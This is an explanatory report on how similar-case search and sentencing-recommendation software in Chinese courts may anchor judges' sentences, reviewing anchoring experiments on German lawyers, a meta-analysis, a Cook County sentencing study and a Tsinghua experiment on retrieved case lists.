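# Anchoring and automation bias in judges' use of recommended cases and sentences

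## What the court tools display and how influence is measured

Courts across China give judges software that searches past judgments for cases similar to the pending one. These similar-case tools may only list the earlier judgments, or they may also chart the sentences in them, suggest a sentence for the pending case, or warn when a draft judgment departs from the others. Psychologists describe two ways an on-screen display can shift a decision. In anchoring, a number that a person sees just before making a numerical decision pulls the decision toward it. In automation bias, a person relies on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. A display can also pressure judges not to depart from earlier judgments, for instance when a warning goes to their superiors.

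The tools are meant to address an old complaint about unequal sentences. Chinese criminal law sets a minimum and a maximum term for each offence, and the range can be wide. Shi (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Sentencing in Chinese Criminal Justice*, gives the example of rape, which carries three to ten years, and more in aggravated cases. Judges used to choose a term within the range based on personal preference and experience. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued sentencing guidelines for 15 common offences to promote "same case, same sentence", and it later turned to AI for the same purpose.

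A reform of court management also encouraged the use of these tools. Judges once needed a superior's approval before they issued a judgment. According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, the Supreme People's Court abolished that review but feared that standards would then diverge, so it turned to comparison with similar cases as another way to supervise judges. The software has since become common. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* cites a 2023 report on court informatization, according to which over 97% of Chinese courts used systems that push similar cases to judges and 91% used smart sentencing tools. These figures count courts and don't show how often individual judges consult the tools. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions bar AI from ever replacing the judge, but how much it influences judges' decisions remains an open question.

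### What appears on the screen

The simplest tools display a list of past cases. The Supreme People's Court's own system, introduced in 2018, compares past decisions and lists cases with the factors that the judges considered, such as theft or confession. *China*, the Blavatnik School of Government's profile of AI in the country's criminal justice, reports that courts in Inner Mongolia use a program that extracts the facts of the pending case and produces a report of similar cases and relevant legal provisions. Such a list doesn't give the judge a single number to follow. The judge has to open the judgments, compare the facts and find the sentences, and will probably start with the first case listed.

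Other tools summarise past cases for the judge. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the amount of damage, and the software displays the average sentence in past cases that it treats as similar. "Little Judge Bao", a commercial product open to judges, lawyers and defendants, also shows graphs, for example of how many theft cases in Beijing ended in prison and how many in probation. An average of 24 months could come from sentences clustered around 24 months, or from two clusters at 12 and 36 with nothing between them, and a judge who sees only the average cannot tell which.

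Little Judge Bao also suggests a sentence. The user picks the jurisdiction and the offence, then the facts, then the aggravating and mitigating circumstances from a list, and the program produces a table. Shi reproduces a simplified sample:

| Step | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Baseline for the offence | 66 to 69 months |
| Addition for a large sum of money | 1 month |
| Base range | 67 to 70 months |
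| Reduction for mitigating circumstances | 60% |
| Recommended sentence | 27 to 28 months |

The last line is the base range multiplied by 1 − 0.60. Its one-month window makes it look very exact, but the result depends almost entirely on the 60%. The guidelines in the sample allow any reduction from 0 to 60%, and the program used the most lenient figure. With a reduction of 30%, the same table would end at 47 to 49 months. Users can change the percentage, but a judge has to notice that it is adjustable.

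Shanghai's "206 system", which serves both judges and prosecutors, bases its sentence recommendations on more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the accused. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports from fieldwork that prosecutors who see the system's figure first find it very hard to depart from. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) explains that Chinese prosecutors present a sentencing recommendation to the court. The system's figure can therefore reach judges who have not used the system themselves.

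A deviation warning, by contrast, responds to a sentence the judge has already chosen. The platform of Jiangsu province's high court predicts a sentence from material in the case file, calculates a "deviance ratio" between the prediction and the judge's actual sentence, and displays a warning if the ratio passes a fixed threshold. If the ratio were the gap divided by the prediction, a sentence of 36 months against a predicted 24 would score 0.5. Some courts have tried to build a version that automatically alerts the judge's superiors and prompts them to start a supervision procedure. The Diplomat found this function mainly in criminal cases. A judge who receives such a warning gets information about other cases but also faces the prospect of having to explain the sentence.

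### When a judge must search

Judges also have a formal duty to look for similar cases, whatever software they use. It dates from 31 July 2020, when the Supreme People's Court's guiding opinions on similar-case search took effect. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) lists the four situations that trigger it:

- someone proposes to send the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee
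- the rule for deciding the case is unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one
- a court president or division head orders a search
- "other relevant circumstances"

The duty therefore does not cover every case, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) stresses. Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, thinks this limit matters less than it seems, because internal supervision is so broad and the last category so flexible that searching has quickly become an integral part of judicial work.

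The opinions rank cases by the court they come from. The first tier is Guiding Cases, which are judgments that the Supreme People's Court has selected and edited as models for all courts. The second is that court's "typical" cases and its judgments, the third is the provincial high court's reference cases and judgments, and the last is judgments of the judge's own court and the courts above it. Once the judge finds a similar case in one tier, he or she may stop searching. In the tiers below the Guiding Cases, judgments from the past three years take priority.

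A case's rank also determines its legal weight. A judge who finds a similar Guiding Case must "consult and follow" it, but may use other cases as a reference. Xu counted only 229 Guiding Cases by May 2024, so a great many searches must return only cases that are not formally binding. China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020) reports that two Supreme People's Court judges nonetheless attribute an "implicit" binding force to these lower tiers. They consider it strongest for judgments of the high courts and the Supreme People's Court, which can review lower courts' decisions. The expectation that judges follow similar cases has since become stricter. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures* reports that the court's May 2024 procedures for its new People's Court Case Database require judges to search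 the database and rule in line with similar cases in it.

Sentencing tools may not list cases in order of legal authority, because they look for similarity in the text and factors of past judgments. A program that sorts only by similarity could put a local court's judgment above a Guiding Case, and the judge would have to correct the order manually.

### Two kinds of influence

Anchoring is the shift of a numerical judgment towards an anchor, a number seen beforehand, whether or not that number carries information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes the best-known demonstration, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number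 on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 answered 25%, and people who saw 65 answered 45%. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, so any influence it had on the answers was a mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on advice because it comes from an automated system, and to stop checking things independently as a result. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice. For example, a tool might miss an earlier defendant's previous conviction and list the case as similar to that of a first offender. If the judge copies the earlier sentence, the mistake enters the judgment. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. A judge who sees no deviation warning may take its absence as approval and not check whether the draft overlooks a mitigating fact.

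A case that Shi discusses illustrates the omission error. Zhao Chunhua ran a park stall where visitors shot at balloons with toy guns. The trial court sentenced her to three and a half years for illegal possession of guns; the appeal court upheld the conviction but changed the sentence to three years with probation. Shi uses the case to argue that detailed guidelines lead judges to ignore circumstances not mentioned in them. The programmers of Little Judge Bao built it on the factors in those same guidelines. If a list of tick-boxes has no entry for a harmless purpose, a judge who relies on the list may well overlook that purpose.

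Anchoring requires a number, which can come from any source, such as a wheel, a prosecutor, a victim's lawyer or a chart. Automation bias requires a machine but not a number, so it can also affect judgments about whether two cases are alike or whether the file is complete. A suggested sentence on a screen can trigger both at once. To separate them, an experimenter could show one group of judges "24 months" as the software's suggestion and another group the same figure as a colleague's. If both groups shift equally toward that figure, the software adds nothing to the effect. If the first group shifts further, or checks the file less, reliance on the software is part of the cause.

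### Two measures

The anchoring index compares two groups of people who see different anchors:

anchoring index = (median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved apart by as much as the anchors did. If the wheel's two answers are treated as group medians, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. With an equally strong effect, sentences in identical cases would differ by a little over four months if the displays differed by 12 months. The index describes groups, so it cannot identify which judges the anchor moved. A third group that answers with no anchor is needed to show whether the high number raised the answers or the low one lowered them.

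The weight of advice follows one person from a first estimate to a final one:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who first thinks of 36 months, sees 24 on the screen and settles on 30 has moved six months out of a possible twelve, so the weight is (30 − 36) / (24 − 36) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the display scores 0, and one who adopts the displayed figure scores 1. The measure works poorly when the first estimate is close to the advice. A judge who goes from 25 to 24 on seeing 24 also scores 1, despite moving only one month, and when the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

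The weight of advice is also hard to measure in courts for a practical reason. It requires a first estimate, and a judge who opens the tool before settling on a figure never forms one. Wu and Lin propose, as a safeguard, that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If judges also wrote that opinion down, researchers could calculate the weight from real files. Deviation warnings already come closer to providing a first estimate, because the draft that triggers the warning can serve as one if someone keeps it.

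### When following the number is no error

Both measures record movement, and moving towards a displayed number can be sensible. Where the law allows a sentence of three to ten years, the sentences other judges gave for similar conduct are among the best evidence of what equal treatment requires. In some cases judges are also legally required to consider them. A judge who scored 0 after finding a relevant Guiding Case would be ignoring the Supreme People's Court's instructions.

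Collins uses the general point to criticize a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who set out to show "anchoring bias" in people working with AI. Participants saw students' records and a model's predictions, and predicted whether each student would pass a class. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match. In the test, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Participants with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than those with less time, and the researchers took this as a sign that more time reduces anchoring.

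Collins doubts that there was an anchor. The participants had been given good reason to trust the model, and someone who trusts a source of stated accuracy has a prior, a starting belief that further evidence should revise. A participant's disagreement with the model also doesn't show whether they adjusted away from its answer or deferred to it until they saw a clear reason not to. (Anchoring as defined here requires a number, and the participants judged pass or fail, so the task could not have shown it.) The second experiment also supports Collins. People without the model did better than assisted people when the model was wrong, but worse when it was right. Conditions that made participants less likely to follow bad advice also made them less likely to follow good advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

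A little arithmetic shows what sensible reliance would look like. Suppose the judge's first estimate and the displayed figure are independent attempts at the same right answer, neither of them slanted. The combination with the smallest expected squared error then gives the display this weight:

best weight = variance of the judge's errors / (variance of the judge's errors + variance of the display's errors)

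If the judge's own estimate and the display are equally reliable, the best weight is 0.5, the weight used by the judge who went from 36 to 30 months. If the display's errors are typically twice as large as the judge's, their variance is four times as large, and the best weight falls to 0.2. The same move to 30 months would then be too large. The weight of advice alone therefore cannot show that a judge is biased. We also need to know how good the advice was and whether the judge moved less when it was worse.

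Collins goes further and argues that people usually give algorithms too little weight, since in most statistical tasks the algorithm alone does better than either the person alone or the two together. This argument applies less well to sentencing. A prediction that a student will pass can be checked against the result, but no later event shows that 30 months was the correct sentence for a theft, and a tool that predicts past sentences accurately will reproduce whatever was wrong with them. The warning about labels still applies. The clearest evidence of bias comes from a number that the judge knows to be irrelevant, or from a displayed error that the judge could have caught and did not.

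### Reasoned consistency and convergence on the display

The same distinction applies to a whole court. Its consistency is reasoned when like cases end alike because judges compared their facts and law and could explain why they match. *How Chinese Judges Search for Similar Cases* (China Justice Observer, 2020) summarises an article on this comparison by Yu Tongzhi, a judge of the Supreme People's Court. A judge deciding a case identifies the "necessary facts", those on which the legal conclusion depends. The pending case must share all of them with the Guiding Case, and the remaining differences must not be significant enough to change the conclusion. Much of this depends on the judge's discretion, because the judge has to decide which facts are necessary.

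Convergence on the display means that decisions become more alike because judges move towards what the system shows, whether or not it is right. This also narrows the spread of sentences, and a court administration that mainly wants uniform results may not mind which kind of convergence it gets. One contributor to Supreme People's Court Monitor suggests that the dominant motive behind the search requirement is arguably internal administrative consistency, more than respect for precedent.

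Little Judge Bao's sample table illustrates why a sentence that matches the program's figure was not necessarily influenced by it. Two judges may both impose 28 months, one because the defendant's confession and compensation justify the full 60% reduction, and the other because the program displays that figure. If the program had applied a 30% reduction and displayed 47 to 49 months, the first judge would have had a reason to correct it.

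## Experiments on judges and suggested numbers

A number that a judge knows is irrelevant to a case should not affect the sentence. Starting in 2001, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether such numbers influence German lawyers. They gave each participant a case file, the relevant passages of the penal code and a number, and asked for a sentence.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews the series. Most of the experiments used one of two case files. In one, a woman has stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The other concerns an alleged rape and includes statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses, and opinions from medical and psychological experts. Legal experts helped to write both files, and the participants found them realistic and complete. Experienced judges still disagreed widely, with decisions ranging from acquittal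 to 15 months for the shoplifting and from acquittal to five and a half years for the alleged rape. This disagreement left plenty of room for an arbitrary number to influence their decisions.

### Prosecutors, a journalist and dice

In the rape case, the number was usually the prosecutor's demand, 12 months for some participants and 34 for others. Those who read the higher demand gave longer sentences. But a prosecutor is a legal expert, so a judge might learn something about the case from the demand. Englich and Mussweiler therefore gave the prosecutor's role to a first-year computer science student, and experienced trial judges' sentences still shifted towards the student's figure. In later versions, a journalist asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year (or three years), or a spectator shouted that the court should give the man five years (or set him free).

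In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used numbers that they presented as random. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read the shoplifting file and a demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random. In another version, participants set the demand by throwing dice and wrote the result into their questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give either a three or a nine. All participants then said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence. In both versions, participants with the nine-month demand gave longer sentences. Of those who threw the dice, 79% said afterwards that the demand was not relevant to their decision.

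The people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some early experience of criminal courts, not judges. The practising judges took part in the version with the written instruction, and Englich reports their results together with those of the prosecutors.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, converted the results of these and other experiments to a common scale. Its measure, d, is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. At a d of 0.8, roughly four in five people shown the high number give an answer above the average of those shown the low number.

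| Source of the number | Participants | Low and high number | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, followed by the defence | Judges and prosecutors | 12 and 34 months | 42 | 1.06 |
| Journalist's question | Experienced legal professionals | 1 and 3 years | 42 | 0.83 |
| Demand described as random | Judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 months | 39 | 0.71 |
| Demand set by dice | Junior lawyers | 3 and 9 months | 52 | 0.80 |
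| Heckler, one comparison | Trainees | Acquittal and 5 years | 90 | 0.92 |
| Heckler, other comparison | Trainees | Acquittal and 5 years | 84 | 0.16 |

These effects are large, but the samples are small. With only 39 people, the confidence interval for the demand described as random starts barely above zero. The two heckler results also differ widely. *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) offers a likely reason. In the heckler experiment, anchoring could disappear when participants weren't asked to judge the number first. Most of the German experiments did ask whether the figure was too high or too low, whereas a judge in court can ignore a heckler.

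Experience did not reduce anchoring in these studies. The suggested number shifted the sentences of criminal law specialists as much as those of other lawyers. The specialists felt much more certain of their sentences, but certainty was unrelated to the size of the shift. A judge's confidence that a figure on the screen had no effect is therefore poor evidence that the judge was not influenced.

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found a similar effect on awards of money. In an experiment published in 2000, they described a civil claim to US magistrate judges, who handle many civil cases in the federal courts, and asked them to award damages. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless motion from the defendant, who argued that the claim was worth less than the $75,000 needed to bring it in federal court. These judges awarded less than the others (d = 0.42). The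 study had 167 judges, of whom Bystranowski and colleagues count 116 in this comparison. The $75,000 was a legal threshold that applied to every such claim, so it carried no information about the plaintiff's injuries, and nobody had proposed it as the award.

### When prosecution and defence both name a figure

Criminal courts normally also hear a sentencing demand from the defence, but Englich and her colleagues doubted that it offsets the influence of the prosecutor's. They asked lawyers to act as defence counsel in the rape case. Those who had read the prosecutor's demand for 34 months recommended longer sentences for their own client than those who had read the demand for 12 months, though none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. The researchers then showed each pair of demands to another group of judges and prosecutors. This group also gave longer sentences when the prosecutor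 had demanded more, mostly because the higher demand had already raised the defence's recommendation.

Englich concluded that speaking first gives the prosecution an advantage, and that courts may have to reconsider the order of closing speeches. In an experiment she ran with Rost on the shoplifting case, the defence always asked for one month, and the prosecutor's demand affected the sentences only when it came first. Participants could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but they did not give lower sentences after the strong ones.

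Imhoff and Nickolaus, at the University of Mainz, tested the claim about order in a larger study and published their predictions in advance. They recruited 475 law students from criminal law lectures at several universities. In the manslaughter case they used, a man catches his partner kissing another man in a bar and hits him over the head with a bottle, and the victim dies in hospital. German law allows one to ten years for this offence, and up to 15 in severe cases. The students read a police report, a doctor's report, the indictment, witness statements, the defendant's criminal record and both closing speeches. The table gives their average sentences in months.

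| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Prosecution speaks first | Defence speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Order made a difference of less than two months in every row, much less than the demands themselves made. Sentences rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for 48 months more, and fell by 17 to 18 months when the defence asked for 48 months less. If we use averages instead of medians, the anchoring index is about 0.3 for the prosecution and between 0.35 and 0.38 for the defence.

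This is better evidence on the effect of order than the earlier result, which Imhoff and Nickolaus trace to an unpublished manuscript. But it does not address part of Englich's worry, that the prosecutor's demand may influence the defence's, because the experimenters in Mainz wrote the defence's demand themselves. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced defence lawyers would move towards the prosecutor's figure, but they did not test this.

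Showing students the same two demands made their sentences vary more when the demands were far apart. The demands in the first and last rows of the table have the same midpoint, 90 months, and led to nearly the same average sentences. When the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 months in one group and 21 in the other. When they were 126 months apart, it was 31 and 28. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students adjusted from the high demand and others from the low one. The same pattern would also appear if every student combined the two demands but the weights differed from student to student.

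The students may not have made a mistake, since a lawyer's demand can be useful information, as Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge. The experiments with dice and the $75,000 threshold are stronger evidence of error, but the Mainz experiment better shows how far ordinary courtroom numbers move a sentence.

### What 29 studies show together

Bystranowski and colleagues looked for every experiment that varied a number in a legal case and then asked participants for a numerical decision, such as a prison term or an award. Their search ended in 2019 and found 29 studies with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. Most participants were laypeople, often acting as jurors. Only 2,177 had legal training, including 244 law students.

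The meta-analysis separates two study designs. The average d was 0.58 in studies that compared a group shown a number with a group shown none, and 0.91 in studies that compared a group shown a high number with a group shown a low one. We'd expect the second figure to be larger, since two numbers can shift the groups' answers in opposite directions. Bystranowski and colleagues add that people who see no number may think of one themselves, which spreads out the answers in that group and makes the effect look smaller.

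Lawyers were slightly less susceptible than laypeople in both designs (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94), and effects were somewhat smaller in criminal than in civil cases, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Legal limits on the answer did not reliably reduce the effect, which was larger with a fixed range in one design and smaller in the other. Medium-sized numbers had the strongest effect. Very high numbers tended to have a weaker effect, though they still raised answers.

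Bystranowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of irrelevant numbers (such as a heckler's shout), potentially relevant ones (such as a party's demand) and relevant ones (such as awards in similar cases). In the experiments with a no-number group, the average effects were 0.52, 0.57 and 0.59, respectively. In the other design, they were 0.72, 1.08 and 0.65, but the last figure is based on only two effects.

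Comparing different studies gives only a rough measure of how relevance affects anchoring, because the cases and participants also differ. Glöckner and Englich varied relevance within a single experiment in 2015. In the meta-analysis, the effect size was d = 1.49 for a relevant number and d = 0.74 for an irrelevant one, with 44 people in each comparison. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite the same paper as showing no anchoring from irrelevant numbers. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the confidence interval for the irrelevant number only just excludes zero. Relevance probably strengthens the effect, but the evidence is too thin to say by how much, and it gives no reason to trust judges to filter out a bad number.

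All these averages are probably too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and a small study needs a large effect to look striking. Bystranowski and colleagues found the lopsided pattern that this would produce. They used a standard correction, which estimates how many weak results are missing and adds them back. It added 14 effects to each design and lowered the averages from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62. The corrected effects are moderate and still clearly above zero, but the correction is rough and works poorly when true effects vary between settings, as they surely do here.

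### Why a number pulls

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. A judge who reads a demand for 34 months finds it too high, works downwards and stops at the first figure that seems acceptable. If any sentence from 18 to 28 months would seem acceptable, that judge stops at 28, while a judge who starts from 12 works upwards and stops at 18. This account doesn't explain why plausible demands also pull decisions towards them, since a judge who reads a demand for 24 months has no reason to adjust.

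The account also predicts that people in a hurry will stop sooner and stay closer to the number. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues turned this into a formal model and tested it in four studies with 898 people. Giving people less time did not bring their estimates closer to the anchor. In two of the studies, anchoring disappeared when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. Those two studies provide little evidence about time pressure, since there was no anchoring for it to change. Röseler and colleagues would discard the present version of the model, but they still think that some other adjustment model is the most promising route. Their result also counts against the common advice that judges need only slow down.

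Mussweiler and Strack proposed a different explanation, which they call selective accessibility. When a judge considers whether five years would be right for a rape, the judge thinks of facts that would justify five years, such as the defendant's use of force. Those facts are still fresh in the judge's mind at sentencing, so they carry more weight than the mitigating ones. Experience doesn't necessarily reduce this effect, because an experienced judge can recall more facts and past cases that fit the number.

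Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested this account with a variant of the dice experiment. After throwing the dice and comparing the demand with the case, legal experts sorted words on a computer screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those with the high demand sorted the incriminating words much faster than those with the low demand. The dice had apparently changed which side of the case came to mind. But the test measured sorting speed, so it doesn't prove that the incriminating facts lengthened the sentences.

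Later work has weakened this account too. Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 failing to replicate one of its key results. The account also implies that numbers should have a larger effect when people have to compare them with the case first. In the meta-analysis, the comparison made no difference in the experiments with a no-number group (0.59 against 0.58). In the experiments that used a high and a low number, the effect was larger with the comparison (1.06 against 0.78), but not significantly.

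Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggest that a number may change how people use the scale without changing their opinion of the case. A judge who has just read "nine months" would think the theft no more serious than before, but six months would now sound lenient. Bystranowski and colleagues found no legal experiment designed to test this idea, and they suspect that each theory explains only part of the effect.

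The right safeguard depends on which account of anchoring is correct. If a number changes which facts come to mind, a judge could write sincere and well-supported reasons for a sentence that the number had shifted, and a reader would see nothing wrong. In that case, listing the facts on both sides before seeing any figure would help. If the number changes only the scale, the judge's view of the facts is sound, and the mistake occurs when the judge converts that view into months.

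### Sentences after a murder case in Cook County

All of this evidence comes from people who knew that nobody would go to prison. Srinivasan's working paper *Judicial Scarring* (2023) instead covers 117,915 real felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, from March 2011 to December 2022. First-degree murder carries a sentence of at least 20 years in Illinois. Srinivasan studied how judges sentence the next defendants after sentencing a murderer.

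For each murder sentencing, he compared the judge's other sentences in the 100 days before and after it with those of judges in the same courthouse who sentenced no murderer in that period. He adjusted for the class of the charge and for the defendant's race, sex and age. Before the murder sentencing, the two groups' sentences differed by less than five days on average. In the ten days after it, the judge's sentences were 97 days longer than expected from the comparison, or 13% of the average sentence. Over the following 90 days, they were still 37 days longer.

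Srinivasan is right to call this an anchoring-like effect, because sentencing a murderer exposes a judge to far more than a large number. It may leave the judge angry, frightened or more convinced that violent crime is common. Srinivasan can rule out lasting changes, such as a permanently harsher view of crime, because the effect fades. The increase was also 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others. A vivid memory of the murderer fits this result better than the number alone, since a figure of 20 years would raise every sentence, whatever the defendant's race.

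The estimate is also open to doubt because a judge who expects a heavy week might postpone serious cases until after the murder sentencing. Srinivasan found slightly more serious charges in the ten days afterwards, and although he controls for the class of the charge, he cannot see how grave each crime was within its class. Such postponement is less likely because hearings are usually fixed weeks or months ahead by agreement with both sides. He also calculates the uncertainty as if the sentences were independent of one another after his adjustments. If they aren't, the estimate is less certain than it looks.

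Even if the whole effect were anchoring, it would be weak relative to the anchor. The 97-day effect is 1.5% of the roughly 6,500 days between the average sentence of 756 days and the 20-year minimum for murder. The Mainz students' sentences moved by about a third of the change in the demand. But the students saw plausible proposals for the case they were judging, and a sentence for murder is not a proposal for how to sentence a burglar.

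### From the questionnaire to the courtroom

Critics of these experiments usually object that a number stands out more in a page of text than it would in a real case file. This objection has some support in the meta-analysis's experiments with a no-number group, where written materials of more than 1,000 words produced a somewhat smaller effect than shorter ones (0.43 against 0.55). In the experiments comparing high and low numbers, however, length made little difference (0.91 against 0.95), and recordings of mock trials did not weaken the effect in either design. A text of 1,000 words is also much shorter than the file in a contested criminal case, so we can infer little from these results about the effect of a number in a file of several hundred pages.

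Real case files also contain many more numbers. Only two effects in the meta-analysis come from cases with several competing figures, and they average 0.66, compared with 0.84 for cases with a single figure. Judges deciding real cases also have more reason to take care. Imhoff and Nickolaus concede that people probably think less hard about a hypothetical sentence, which would exaggerate the influence of a number. Bystranowski and colleagues mention some evidence that reminding decision-makers of their accountability reduces anchoring, but they found too few such studies to analyse.

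Court records alone can't show whether prosecutors' demands influence judges' sentences. In the German and Spanish court files that researchers have examined, sentences rise with the demands. But prosecutors ask for harsher sentences in more serious cases, so the two would rise together even if no judge ever looked at the demand. The same problem affects any study of Chinese prosecutors' recommendations. We also can't assume that even the direction of the effect in laboratory results is right. According to Srinivasan, the experiment closest to his own setting, from 1976, found that an ordinary crime looked milder after a grave one, the opposite of what he found.

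The German participants decided alone, and nobody could appeal against their sentences. In court, colleagues and higher courts provide a check, but they may not catch this kind of error. The lowest and highest averages in Mainz, about 85 and 103 months, were both within the normal legal range for manslaughter. An appeal court that saw only one of those sentences would have little reason to change it. On a panel of three judges, one judge's harshness can offset another's leniency, but if all three have seen the same figure, averaging their views won't remove any shift they share.

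## Lists and charts of past sentences

In the German experiments, the anchor usually came from someone in the courtroom. A similar-case tool instead shows sentences that courts have imposed, each linked to a judgment with its own facts. A judge can learn from those judgments, but the choice of cases may also raise or lower the judge's own sentence without the judge noticing.

In one of the first experiments on this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing recruited 94 master's and doctoral students in criminal law, 82 of whom had passed China's national judicial exam (*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, 2023). The participants acted as judges and sentenced the defendants in four real cases.

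### Six cases chosen by severity

The four cases came from LeCaRDv2, a research collection that pairs criminal cases with similar judgments. For each case, a search program had picked 30 similarly worded judgments from more than 55,000. The researchers chose one case each of intentional injury, robbery, rape and murder, because the law allows a wide range of sentences for these crimes. They told participants which crime the defendant had committed and which legal provisions applied, so that participants only had to decide the sentence.

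They then sorted each set of 30 judgments from the lightest sentence to the heaviest, divided it into three groups of ten, and drew six judgments at random:

- the light list had three light and three middle judgments
- the mixed list had two of each kind
- the harsh list had three middle and three harsh judgments

Each participant got a new random list type for each case, so the same person might see a light list for the robbery and a harsh one for the rape. The researchers excluded five people who finished in under 30 minutes, which a pilot study had shown to be too fast for serious work. Of the remaining 89, between 26 and 33 saw each type of list in each case. The table gives their average sentences in months. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lists had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

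| Case | Real sentence | Light list | Mixed list | Harsh list | p, light and mixed | p, mixed and harsh | p, light and harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.74 | 5.73 | 7.28 | 0.0646 | 0.1293 | 0.5567 |
| Robbery | 42 | 32.93 | 37.10 | 49.60 | 0.4832 | 0.0241 | below 0.0001 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.53 | 34.00 | 38.68 | 0.2052 | 0.0422 | 0.0048 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.53 | 135.08 | 161.45 | 0.1997 | 0.0081 | 0.0440 |

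Compared with the mixed list, the harsh list raised the average sentence by a third in the robbery case, a fifth in the murder case and a seventh in the rape case. The harsh list replaced only the mixed list's two light judgments, with one more middle judgment and one more harsh one.

One of the murder figures is probably a misprint. The light and mixed groups differ by 1.45 months, with a printed p-value of 0.1997. Judging by the other two murder comparisons, the sentences varied so much that a gap this small should give a p-value above 0.8. The difference is not significant at either value.

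Running twelve comparisons also makes a false positive more likely. If the lists had no effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 46%. A strict correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0042, and only the robbery comparison between the light and harsh lists meets it. But the harsh list produced a higher average sentence than the mixed list in all four cases. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, gives a combined value of about 0.0006 for those four comparisons. The same people sentenced all four defendants, so the tests aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

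### Why the light lists had less effect

The light lists did not significantly lower sentences compared with the mixed list in any of the cases. Average sentences with the light lists were lower for robbery and rape, and slightly higher for injury and murder.

In the rape case, the light list lowered the average sentence by 3.5 months and the harsh list raised it by 4.7. Only the second difference was significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so this doesn't prove that people respond more to severity than to leniency. The law may also have left little room for lower sentences. Three years is normally the minimum for rape, and participants with the mixed list already averaged 34 months. They would have needed a legal ground to go much lower, and one may not have existed in this case.

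The make-up of the lists matters too. If L, M and H are the average sentences in the light, middle and harsh groups of judgments, the expected averages of the three lists are:

light list = (L + M) / 2

mixed list = (L + M + H) / 3

harsh list = (M + H) / 2

Suppose that L is 12 months, M is 24 and H is 60, since a few very long sentences often stretch the upper end. The lists then average 18, 32 and 42 months, so the light list is 14 months below the mixed one and the harsh list is only 10 months above it. People responded more to the harsh list, but if they had followed the average, they should have responded more to the light one.

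People who looked for the typical case in the middle of the list would behave differently. If every judgment had its group's average sentence, the medians of the three lists would be 18, 24 and 42 months, and the harsh list would have the larger effect. The robbery results look more like this, with median sentences of 24, 24 and 48 months. But Wang and colleagues don't report the sentences in the lists, so we can't use their paper to tell which of these explanations is right or to calculate an anchoring index.

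### Milder penalties after harsher cases

In the injury case, four of the 30 participants with the mixed list and six of the 32 with the harsh list chose supervision, which an offender serves in the community, or short-term detention. Both are milder than imprisonment under Chinese law. Oddly, nobody with the light list chose either. The averages in the table can hide this difference because they count months regardless of the type of penalty.

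Wang and colleagues interviewed all ten of these participants, who said the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some had found similarities with the listed cases and concluded that the mitigating facts called for a milder penalty. Others thought the defendant's conduct was much less serious than that in the listed cases. They reasoned that since those offenders had received less than a year in prison, this defendant should not go to prison at all.

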